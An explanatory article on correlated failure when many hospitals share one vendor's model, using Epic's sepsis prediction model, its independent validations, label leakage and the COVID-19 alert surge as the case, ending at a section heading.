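# Correlated failure when one vendor's model is used by hundreds of institutions

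## What it means for one model to fail at many institutions

A hospital that installs electronic health record (EHR) software can often switch on predictive models from the same vendor. A common one warns of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The software computes a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a level the hospital has chosen.

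The electronic health record vendor Epic Systems reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the current version of its sepsis model in August 2025. More than 100 organizations still ran Epic Sepsis Model version 1, which dates from 2018. Both figures appear in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

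In a monoculture, many institutions make the same kind of decision with the same model, or with models that share major parts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined the narrower case of one identical algorithm, and *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the term to shared components. Examples include employers who screen applicants with one vendor's software and offices that send their documents to the same large language model. Sharing spreads the cost of building a good model over many users, but it may also lead to correlated failure, in which failures at different institutions occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

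### How a vendor's model reaches a hospital

Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals, and its customers can run them as they are or first adapt them to their own data. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and put Epic's share of the US inpatient market at 41.3% in 2025. The adaptation, called local training, keeps the vendor's design but fits the model to one institution's past patients before it is used there. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past hospital or emergency department visits to train the current sepsis model. The inputs are already in the record (age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications), so nobody has to enter anything new.

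That convenience is much of the appeal. A hospital that dislikes the alert can turn it off, but changing its record system is much harder. The commentary *A problem of Epic proportion* lists the cost of switching among the barriers that keep smaller vendors out.

The sepsis model is proprietary, so Epic does not have to publish its workings or test results. Epic reports its own performance figures in a "model brief" for each model, but the reference list in Patel and colleagues' review marks these briefs as requiring institutional access. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as their source for Epic's own test results on the current sepsis model.

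A hospital can test a model that it cannot look inside by comparing the model's scores with its records of which patients later developed sepsis. Testing is harder for outsiders because, as Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, developers can make some models available only as software or through a particular server. Independent testing of such a model therefore falls largely to researchers at institutions that already run it.

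External validation tests a model on patients from institutions that played no part in building it. Testers apply the model exactly as its developers specified, without refitting it, because refitting would produce a different model. They then compare its predictions with what happened. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data, so it gives little warning of problems elsewhere. Riley and colleagues advise readers to expect some mismatch between predicted and observed risks in any external validation, and more of it the further the new patients differ from those used to develop the model.

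Local validation is an institution's test of a model on its own patients. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies say that each site should ideally run a statistically rigorous local validation, but they acknowledge that this may not be feasible. In that case, they recommend that the site compare its patients and equipment with those in the published tests, and trust the published figures only where the two are similar. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them first.

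One advantage of monoculture is that when every hospital runs an identical model, one careful external validation is of some use to all of them. Local training weakens this advantage because each hospital then runs its own fitted copy, and a good result for one copy is only indirect evidence about the others.

### The measures, on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose a sepsis model gives each of 1,000 patients a score equal to their predicted risk in percent. Only three different scores occur, and 50 of the patients develop sepsis.

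| Score (predicted risk, %) | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The **alert threshold** is the score above which the model raises an alert. With a threshold of 40, the model flags the 100 patients in the top row. **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 25 of 50, or 50%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 25 of 100, or 25%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 5, the model flags 500 patients and catches 45 of the 50 cases. Sensitivity rises to 90%, and positive predictive value falls to 9%.

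**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting half. The table's 50 cases and 950 non-cases form 47,500 pairs. The case scores higher in 31,775 of them and ties in 11,950, so the AUROC is (31,775 + 11,950 / 2) / 47,500, or 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because the measure does not account for the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

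**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. This invented model is poorly calibrated because every predicted risk is twice the observed one. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a cancer model. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the predictions would then be too low to justify major surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

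Poor calibration matters because people choose thresholds assuming the predicted risks are accurate. A hospital that acts at a predicted risk of 10% is accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. In the middle row of the table, where the score is 10, it would actually get 19.

The model's positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is among a hospital's patients. Suppose a second hospital has 20 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients instead of 50, and the model separates cases from non-cases equally well there. At a threshold of 40, it flags about 87 patients, of whom 10 have sepsis. Sensitivity is still 50% and the AUROC is still 0.79, but positive predictive value drops from 25% to about 11%. Two hospitals can therefore run the same model at the same threshold and get quite different proportions of correct alerts, even if nothing has gone wrong at either.

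### Three routes to correlated failure

Engineers who study nuclear plants divide a joint failure into a cause and a coupling factor. The cause is whatever goes wrong, and the coupling factor is the shared design, maintenance or environment through which it reaches several components at once. When many institutions use the same model, that model is a coupling factor, and the cause can enter in at least three ways.

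A flaw in a shared model can cause more failures at some institutions than at others. Suppose the hospitals that supplied the training data measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in almost every patient who looks unwell. In their data, a missing lactate result is a good sign, so the model learns to lower the risk score when the result is missing. At hospitals that order the test sparingly, the model will then give low scores to some very sick patients. This starts on the day each hospital switches the model on, so none of them has an earlier period of better performance to compare against. The amount of harm will vary with local testing habits.

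**A change in the world.** Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. A new infectious disease can cause it, and so can a new guideline on when to take blood cultures. (The lactate example is also dataset shift in this broad sense, but there the mismatch exists from the start.) When the world changes, a model that worked last month can fail at many sites within weeks, although nobody has changed the model. Hospitals with different models are exposed to the same event, but some of those models might still work, a chance that hospitals sharing one model give up.

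**A vendor update.** A software update can cause failures even when the patients stay the same. Suppose the vendor of the invented model above notices the poor calibration and halves every score, to 25, 5 and 1. The new scores are correctly calibrated, but any hospital that leaves its threshold at 40 will get no more alerts. If the vendor updates all its customers at once, the failures will start at nearly the same time. The vendor can send out a repair the same way, so this kind of failure could be the quickest to end.

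Local training mainly affects the first route. A copy fitted to a hospital's own patients can learn what a missing lactate result means there. But the copies still share the vendor's choice of inputs and its definition of sepsis, and a mistake in either would affect all of them.

### How correlation changes the number of failures

A standard result in probability shows what correlation does to the total. Let *n* be the number of hospitals and *p* the chance that the model fails at any one of them in a given year. Let *r* be the correlation between failure at one hospital and failure at another: 0 if the two are independent, 1 if they always fail or hold up together. The expected number of failing hospitals is *np*, whatever *r* is. The variance of that number is

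*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula has two parts. The first is the sum of the hospitals' individual variances, which are *p*(1 − *p*) each and *np*(1 − *p*) in total. The second comes from hospitals varying together, and it adds *r* times *p*(1 − *p*) for each pair of hospitals, counted in both directions. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, so the second part is much larger than the first when *n* is large. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, by Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, gives the formula in an equivalent form and describes the use of such models for storage systems that break down together and loans that default together.

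For 500 hospitals with a 5% chance of failure each, the numbers are as follows.

| Correlation *r* | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 49 |
| 1 | 25 | 109 |

If failures are independent, between 15 and 35 hospitals fail in nearly every year. At *r* = 1, all 500 fail in one year out of 20 and none fail in the other 19. The average number of failures is the same, but the bad years are far worse. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect by comparing any two hospitals, more than doubles the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures.

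Between these extremes, the shape of the distribution depends on more than *r*. One common choice, the beta-binomial model, lets the failure probability vary from year to year. Elmore (2020), in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*, discusses it for birth defects in litters of laboratory animals, and notes that the counts can cluster at zero and at the maximum, making a count near the expected value very unlikely. For the 500 hospitals at *r* = 0.2, the beta-binomial gives no failures in about 37 years out of 100, and more than 100 failures in roughly one year out of 13. After three or four years with few or no failures, an observer could easily conclude that the vendor's model was safe.

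These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real product. The formula assumes that all hospitals have the same *p* and that every pair has the same *r*, but two hospitals in the same city probably have more in common than two on opposite coasts. If a flaw is present from the start, the draw happens once, when the vendor builds the model, rather than every year. The spread then describes how uncertain a buyer should be beforehand.

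The formula also doesn't show whether sharing a model is worse overall, because sharing may change *p* as well. If a vendor's model is better than what most hospitals could build alone, *p* might fall from 5% to 2.5%. Expected failures would then halve to 12.5, but at *r* = 0.2 the standard deviation would still be about 35, seven times what it would be if hospitals failed independently at the 5% rate. Whether having fewer but more clustered failures is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for 200 hospitals to fail in one year than for 20 to fail in each of ten years.

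The formula also records only whether a hospital fails, so a failure that staff catch in a day counts the same as one that runs for years. In practice, much of the noticing falls to clinicians. The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes them as generally responsible for spotting and reporting problems with these systems, and asks whether they are prepared for it. A clinician sees only one hospital, where a run of missed cases looks like bad luck or a busy month even if 200 other hospitals are having the same problem.

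However, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, suggest that a single shared algorithm might make discrimination and other problems easier to detect, because outcomes trace back to one source instead of many different systems. They are writing about hiring, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals if someone collects and compares results from many sites. No single hospital can do that with its own records. The vendor is better placed to do it if its customers send back their results.

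## The first Epic Sepsis Model: the vendor's claims and the independent tests

Epic Sepsis Model version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of predictive model. It multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the products. If the total is *t*, the predicted risk is

1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure attaches a cost to large coefficients. This pulls the less useful ones toward zero and makes the model less likely to pick up accidents of the training data.

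*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic fitted the model's coefficients to 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015. The inputs include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication orders. Every customer received the same coefficients, so version 1 is a monoculture in the narrowest sense. The score is the predicted risk of sepsis in percent, and Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

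One Colorado health system had a license for the Epic Sepsis Model in 2017, the year before its general release. By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had the model, and 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. Epic's information sheet for customers listed the model's AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83.

An early outside test was fairly encouraging. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) examined 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The study counted a hospitalization as sepsis if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. But the model's score reached 5 a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that clinicians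 often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, so some of these patients had probably already come to their attention. They suggested that the delay arose partly because the model did not run in their emergency departments.

### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a much larger test in June 2021. It covered 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. The team counted a patient as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a billing code for sepsis as well as two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

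The AUROC was 0.63. The model's calibration was also poor.

Scores reached the hospital's alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would evaluate about eight patients for each case of sepsis. Staff who rechecked a patient at every score above 6 to catch sepsis within four hours would evaluate 109 patients for each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

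An alert is most useful when clinicians have not already acted, so the Michigan team counted the sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. There were 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The other 660 flagged sepsis patients received timely antibiotics, as did about 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed. That leaves roughly 680 with neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. On these figures, the model flagged about one in five of the sepsis patients who did not get timely antibiotics, and it raised alerts on 38 patients for each such patient it flagged.

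### Why Epic's figures were higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to the way Epic had built the model. Epic fitted a regression to past encounters and marked an encounter as a case if it carried a billing code for sepsis. Coders work from what clinicians have written in the record, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized would usually get no code. That patient then enters the training data as a non-case, and the model is fitted to give similar patients a low score, even though they are the patients a warning would help most. Billing habits also differ between hospitals and departments, so a code doesn't mean quite the same thing everywhere.

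Epic counted each case as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model's target was therefore sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

Including antibiotic orders among the model's inputs made this worse. In the training data, patients with such orders were much more likely to end up with a sepsis code, so an order raises the score. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 3%, and the coefficient for an antibiotic order is 1 (an invented figure). When the doctor orders antibiotics, the predicted odds of sepsis rise by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, and the predicted risk rises to 7.8%. The score passes a threshold of 6 and triggers an alert, although the patient's condition has not changed and the doctor already suspected an infection.

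An order like this is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it. A test that includes scores from after the order will count the alert as a correct prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and gave each hospitalization its highest score up to a cutoff time, which they varied. The strictest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which they took as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The positive predictive values and sensitivities below are for a threshold of 6.

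| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Every row uses the same model, hospital and definition of sepsis. With all scores counted, the AUROC is higher than any figure Epic reported to customers, so a more generous rule about timing is enough to get from 0.63 to Epic's range without changing the definition of sepsis. In the bottom row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

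In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. A test that counts the model's predictions up to that point, as the 2021 Michigan test did, therefore still credits the model for many patients whom clinicians were already investigating.

Leakage explains only part of the drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The record also contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to the current stay's orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same change of cutoff. This fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that leakage may account for less than half of the drop. The method could also slightly understate the performance of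 both models, because half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had many more chances to receive one high score.

The problem is also hard to attribute to antibiotics alone. The AUROC was 0.55 when Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test or blood culture. The diagnostic orders tend to come earlier, which makes the second evaluation harder. But a model that uses laboratory data can reflect a doctor's suspicion in other ways, so removing antibiotics from the inputs would not necessarily fix the problem.

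### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan setup hypothetical. It said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one, and that each health system has to tune the threshold for its own users. Epic also said the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

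The point about thresholds is true of any alert, but it does not explain the model's poor results. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. Schertz and colleagues later measured this trade-off at five Wake Forest hospitals in North Carolina. When they raised the threshold from 8 to 10, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert fell from 27% to 19%, but the share of sepsis patients flagged before clinicians acted also fell, from about 20% to 13%.

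The 183 patients are a better argument for the alerts. If the alerts had brought them antibiotics sooner, some might have benefited a good deal, and a hospital could reasonably decide that this was worth 38 alerts per patient. But with that many alerts, staff might have stopped reading them.

Epic also said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But Schertz and colleagues, who worked at one of those customers, wrote that an antibiotic order inflates the score by an unknown amount.

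Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Such a link is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because hospitals often change other parts of sepsis care when they install an alert.

Singh conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic and the Michigan team had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and the team considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical use. The difference matters to hospitals because they buy an early warning system to find patients sooner than their staff would, and Epic's figure did not measure that.

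### Later tests at other hospitals

The Wake Forest study covered 60,507 admissions in 2019 and 2020 and used the CDC's definition of sepsis. Over a whole admission the model did well, with a sensitivity of 85% at a threshold of 8. But patients with sepsis confirmed from their records (excluding COVID-19 cases) who reached the threshold did so a median of 68 minutes after the study's reference point, which Schertz and colleagues set 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The typical alert would therefore have come nearly an hour after a clinician had acted. The SIRS criteria, an older checklist of signs of inflammation, identified 43% of these patients before the reference point, compared with 20% for Epic's model. However, the checklist also flagged 58% of patients without sepsis.

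*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters in Houston from 2023. It used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value 7.6%. Half of the alerts on sepsis patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero.

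Part of that result was due to the local setup. In Houston, the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so a score could pass 6 some time before anyone saw a warning. Ostermayer and colleagues also suspected that their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from the people in Epic's training data, but they did not report the model's accuracy separately for each group.

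The 2023 study *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. For example, a cancer patient may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without any infection.

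Such a resemblance between patients with and without sepsis would lower the AUROC. But nine hospitals in one network are too few to separate the three factors, because hospitals that treat many cancer patients also tend to have more sepsis and more complicated patients. The researchers suggested that such models might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. If so, a large academic center could get a worse result than a small community hospital from the same software.

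### The MetroHealth trial

The best evidence in the model's favor comes from MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care with or without a warning system. The trial ran from August to December 2019 and included 598 patients. Its abstract does not name the vendor, but Wong and colleagues list MetroHealth among the sites that used version 1 for alerts before switching to version 2.

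Patients in the warning group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the standard group. They also spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the following 28 days, a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5. The groups did not differ in their use of antibiotics and fluids, so the faster treatment apparently did not come from giving antibiotics to everybody.

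The trial tested a pharmacist's response as well as the model's score, which could explain how a model that does so badly in other studies helped here. When the system flagged a patient, it also notified an emergency department pharmacist, who reviewed the chart and talked to the treating clinician. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. Cheney, in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis in the Emergency Department*, quotes Tarabichi as saying that the time between a doctor's order for antibiotics and their delivery became significantly shorter.

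That detail makes the trial easier to reconcile with the work at Michigan. An alert that appears only after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is useless as a prediction, but it can still prompt a pharmacist to get the drug to the bedside faster. Tarabichi similarly argued in Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates and cut hospital stays* (2021) that the recent studies had assessed the score apart from how hospitals would use it.

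The trial had no group in which pharmacists got involved without the model, so it cannot show how much the score contributed. A cruder trigger, such as the antibiotic order itself, might have worked as well. It was also a small, single-center trial, and its main result was only moderately strong statistically (*p* = 0.039). Still, it measured patient outcomes, which none of the AUROC studies did, and it is a good reason not to conclude that version 1 was useless everywhere it ran.

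### The shared part of the failure

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies for a range of published version 1 AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Three of them are the Colorado test, the 2021 Michigan test and the strictest result from Kamran and colleagues. By elimination, the 0.83 comes from the fourth, *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), from Prisma Health.

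The testers used different methods, so this range may not be due only to how well the model suited each hospital.

| Where and when | Definition of sepsis | Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Colorado hospitals, 2017 | Diagnosis codes | Whole stay | 0.73 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | CDC criteria, or codes plus clinical signs | Before sepsis criteria | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020 | CDC criteria or Medicare's clinical criteria | Whole stay | 0.87 |
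| Michigan, 2018–2020 | CDC criteria or Medicare's clinical criteria | Before the first order | 0.47 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Sepsis-3 | Before sepsis criteria | 0.65 to 0.84 |

The Michigan results alone run from 0.47 to 0.87, which is wider than the published range. The choice of test could therefore account for most of the published range.

The bottom row is a better guide to real differences between sites. When Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four health systems, they left version 1 running silently in the background and scored it by the same rules everywhere. Its coefficients were identical at every site, so the large gap between 0.65 and 0.84 must come from the patients, how each hospital tests and treats them, and how it records what it does. A buyer at the site that scored 0.84 would think Epic's claims were about right.

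Late alerts, by contrast, turned up nearly everywhere researchers looked for them. Alerts came after the first lactate test in Colorado and after the first antibiotic or culture order at Wake Forest, and in Houston they typically gave no lead time. At the four health systems, version 1's accuracy fell below moderate when Wong and colleagues compared it with clinicians' own recognition of sepsis. These studies used different thresholds and definitions, so a quirk of one hospital is an unlikely explanation. The more likely cause is that all the hospitals shared a model whose training label followed clinicians' behavior and whose inputs revealed that behavior. The harm at each hospital would have depended on local factors, such as how quickly its clinicians recognized sepsis unaided and who received the alert.

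A flaw of this kind is also hard for a hospital to find by itself. The natural check is to compare the model's scores with the hospital's own sepsis codes, as the Colorado team did, but this repeats Epic's choice of label. If the hospital also counts every score until discharge, the model may appear to perform better than Epic claimed. Finding the flaw required a different definition of sepsis and a record of when each order was placed. Michigan's result was relevant to every other customer, but customers could only change the threshold, change who responded, or turn the model off. Only Epic could supply a new label and new inputs, and it released version 2 in 2022.

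## The pandemic and sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

Epic fitted version 1 of its sepsis model to patients from 2013 to 2015, and the coefficients stayed the same afterwards. In the spring of 2020, US hospitals cancelled elective surgery to free beds, which began to fill with people who had COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when Epic built the model.

For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the model's scores from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so each day's alert count is also the number of patients who triggered an alert. They then aligned the hospitals'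 data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week starting (days after first case) | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the daily number of alerts stayed between 863 and 983. From the week starting three weeks before the first case to the week starting three weeks after it, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

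Having fewer patients explains some of the rise, from 9% to 21%, in the share of patients who triggered alerts. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. That increase, from 9% to 14%, is less than half of the actual rise. Having fewer patients also cannot explain the additional 410 alerts a day. Those must have come from sicker patients, or from something that raised the scores of patients who would previously have scored lower.

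The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied more. Wong, Cao and colleagues described this variation by hospital size, not by health system, so their results do not show whether the New York hospitals, which the virus hit early and hard, differed from those in St. Louis. Staff may also have seen different numbers from those in the table, because some hospitals used a threshold of 5 and Michigan stopped showing the alerts partway through.

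### How Michigan switched its alerts off

Nurses were the first to notice the rise in alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The daily count across the 24 hospitals rose from 1,042 to 1,363 that week.

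Singh and seven co-authors called the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2021. They wrote that the committee took the model out of use because the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

The 24-hospital study, published four months later with Singh as last author, made the weaker claim that dataset shift could have caused the increase. It did not evaluate the model's accuracy. Neither publication reports how many of Michigan's alerts in April 2020 were correct, so the word "spurious" reflects the judgment of the people who were there.

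The decision to pause doesn't depend on that word, however. Wong, Cao and colleagues pointed out that accurate alerts can also be disruptive when staff have no time to respond to them. The pause also stopped alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis, but the earlier Michigan test suggests that few of them would have benefited from the alerts. In that test, only 7% of sepsis patients both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

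### What changed: the patients, the link or the records

Data can shift in several ways, which affect accuracy differently. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the facts a model receives about patients changes, but the chance of sepsis given those facts stays the same. In a concept shift, the chance of sepsis given the same facts changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard terms but argues that they are not enough to choose a remedy, because different events can produce the same statistical pattern. It therefore also sorts shifts by whether they originate in the population, in how hospitals treat and record patients, or in what a diagnosis means.

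A change in the patients alone can raise the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital has three groups of patients, each with its own fixed chance of triggering an alert on a given day.

| Group | Chance of an alert | Patients before | Alerts before | Patients after | Alerts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective surgery | 1% | 400 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| Moderately ill | 10% | 500 | 50 | 300 | 30 |
| Severely ill | 40% | 100 | 40 | 250 | 100 |
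| All | | 1,000 | 94 | 650 | 131 |

The hospital has 35% fewer patients and 39% more alerts, and the share of patients with an alert rises from 9% to 20%. The model is unchanged and behaves as before within each group. These numbers were chosen to resemble the real ones, so they show only that a change in patient mix could have produced the whole rise, not that it did.

The accuracy of the new alerts depends on how often patients with the same signs have sepsis. Suppose that before the pandemic, 10 of the 40 severely ill patients with an alert had bacterial sepsis. If the extra 150 patients resemble the earlier ones, 25 of the 100 alerts in that group are now correct. If the extra patients all have COVID-19 and no bacterial infection, only 10 of the 100 are correct, though the hospital gets 131 alerts in both cases.

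The main limit of the 24-hospital study is that it counted alerts. A count doesn't show whether the model was correctly detecting sicker patients or misclassifying a viral infection as bacterial sepsis, or how many cases of sepsis it missed.

COVID-19 is an infection that damages organs in severe cases, so an alert on such a patient may correctly identify sepsis, as defined, without prompting any useful action. Wong, Cao and colleagues noted that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial sepsis.

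In this episode, the change in the patients and the change in the link between inputs and outcome were also partly the same event. Butler and colleagues describe a confounder shift, in which a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome becomes more or less common. Here that variable is coronavirus infection, which can cause fever and fast breathing without a bacterial infection. Among infected patients, and separately among uninfected ones, fever may have been about as strong a sign of bacterial sepsis in April as in January. But version 1 had no input for the virus, so it could not separate the two groups, and fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis overall. No vendor's model trained before 2020 could have had that input.

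Recording and practice also changed. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020 and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A hospital that used codes to check its March alerts would have had trouble identifying which patients had COVID-19.

Doctors' orders matter more for the scores themselves. An antibiotic order raises the version 1 score, so if doctors gave COVID-19 patients antibiotics as a precaution, they would have increased the number of alerts. The 24-hospital study did not break the alerts down by input, so the size of this effect is unknown.

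A recent example from Switzerland suggests that the timing of laboratory tests could have a large effect on a model's predictions. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded the predictions of a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a sign that staff were worried about the patient. If a ward is too busy to draw blood, a model like this would give its patients low risk scores even when they are deteriorating.

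### Shifts that reach every hospital and shifts that reach one

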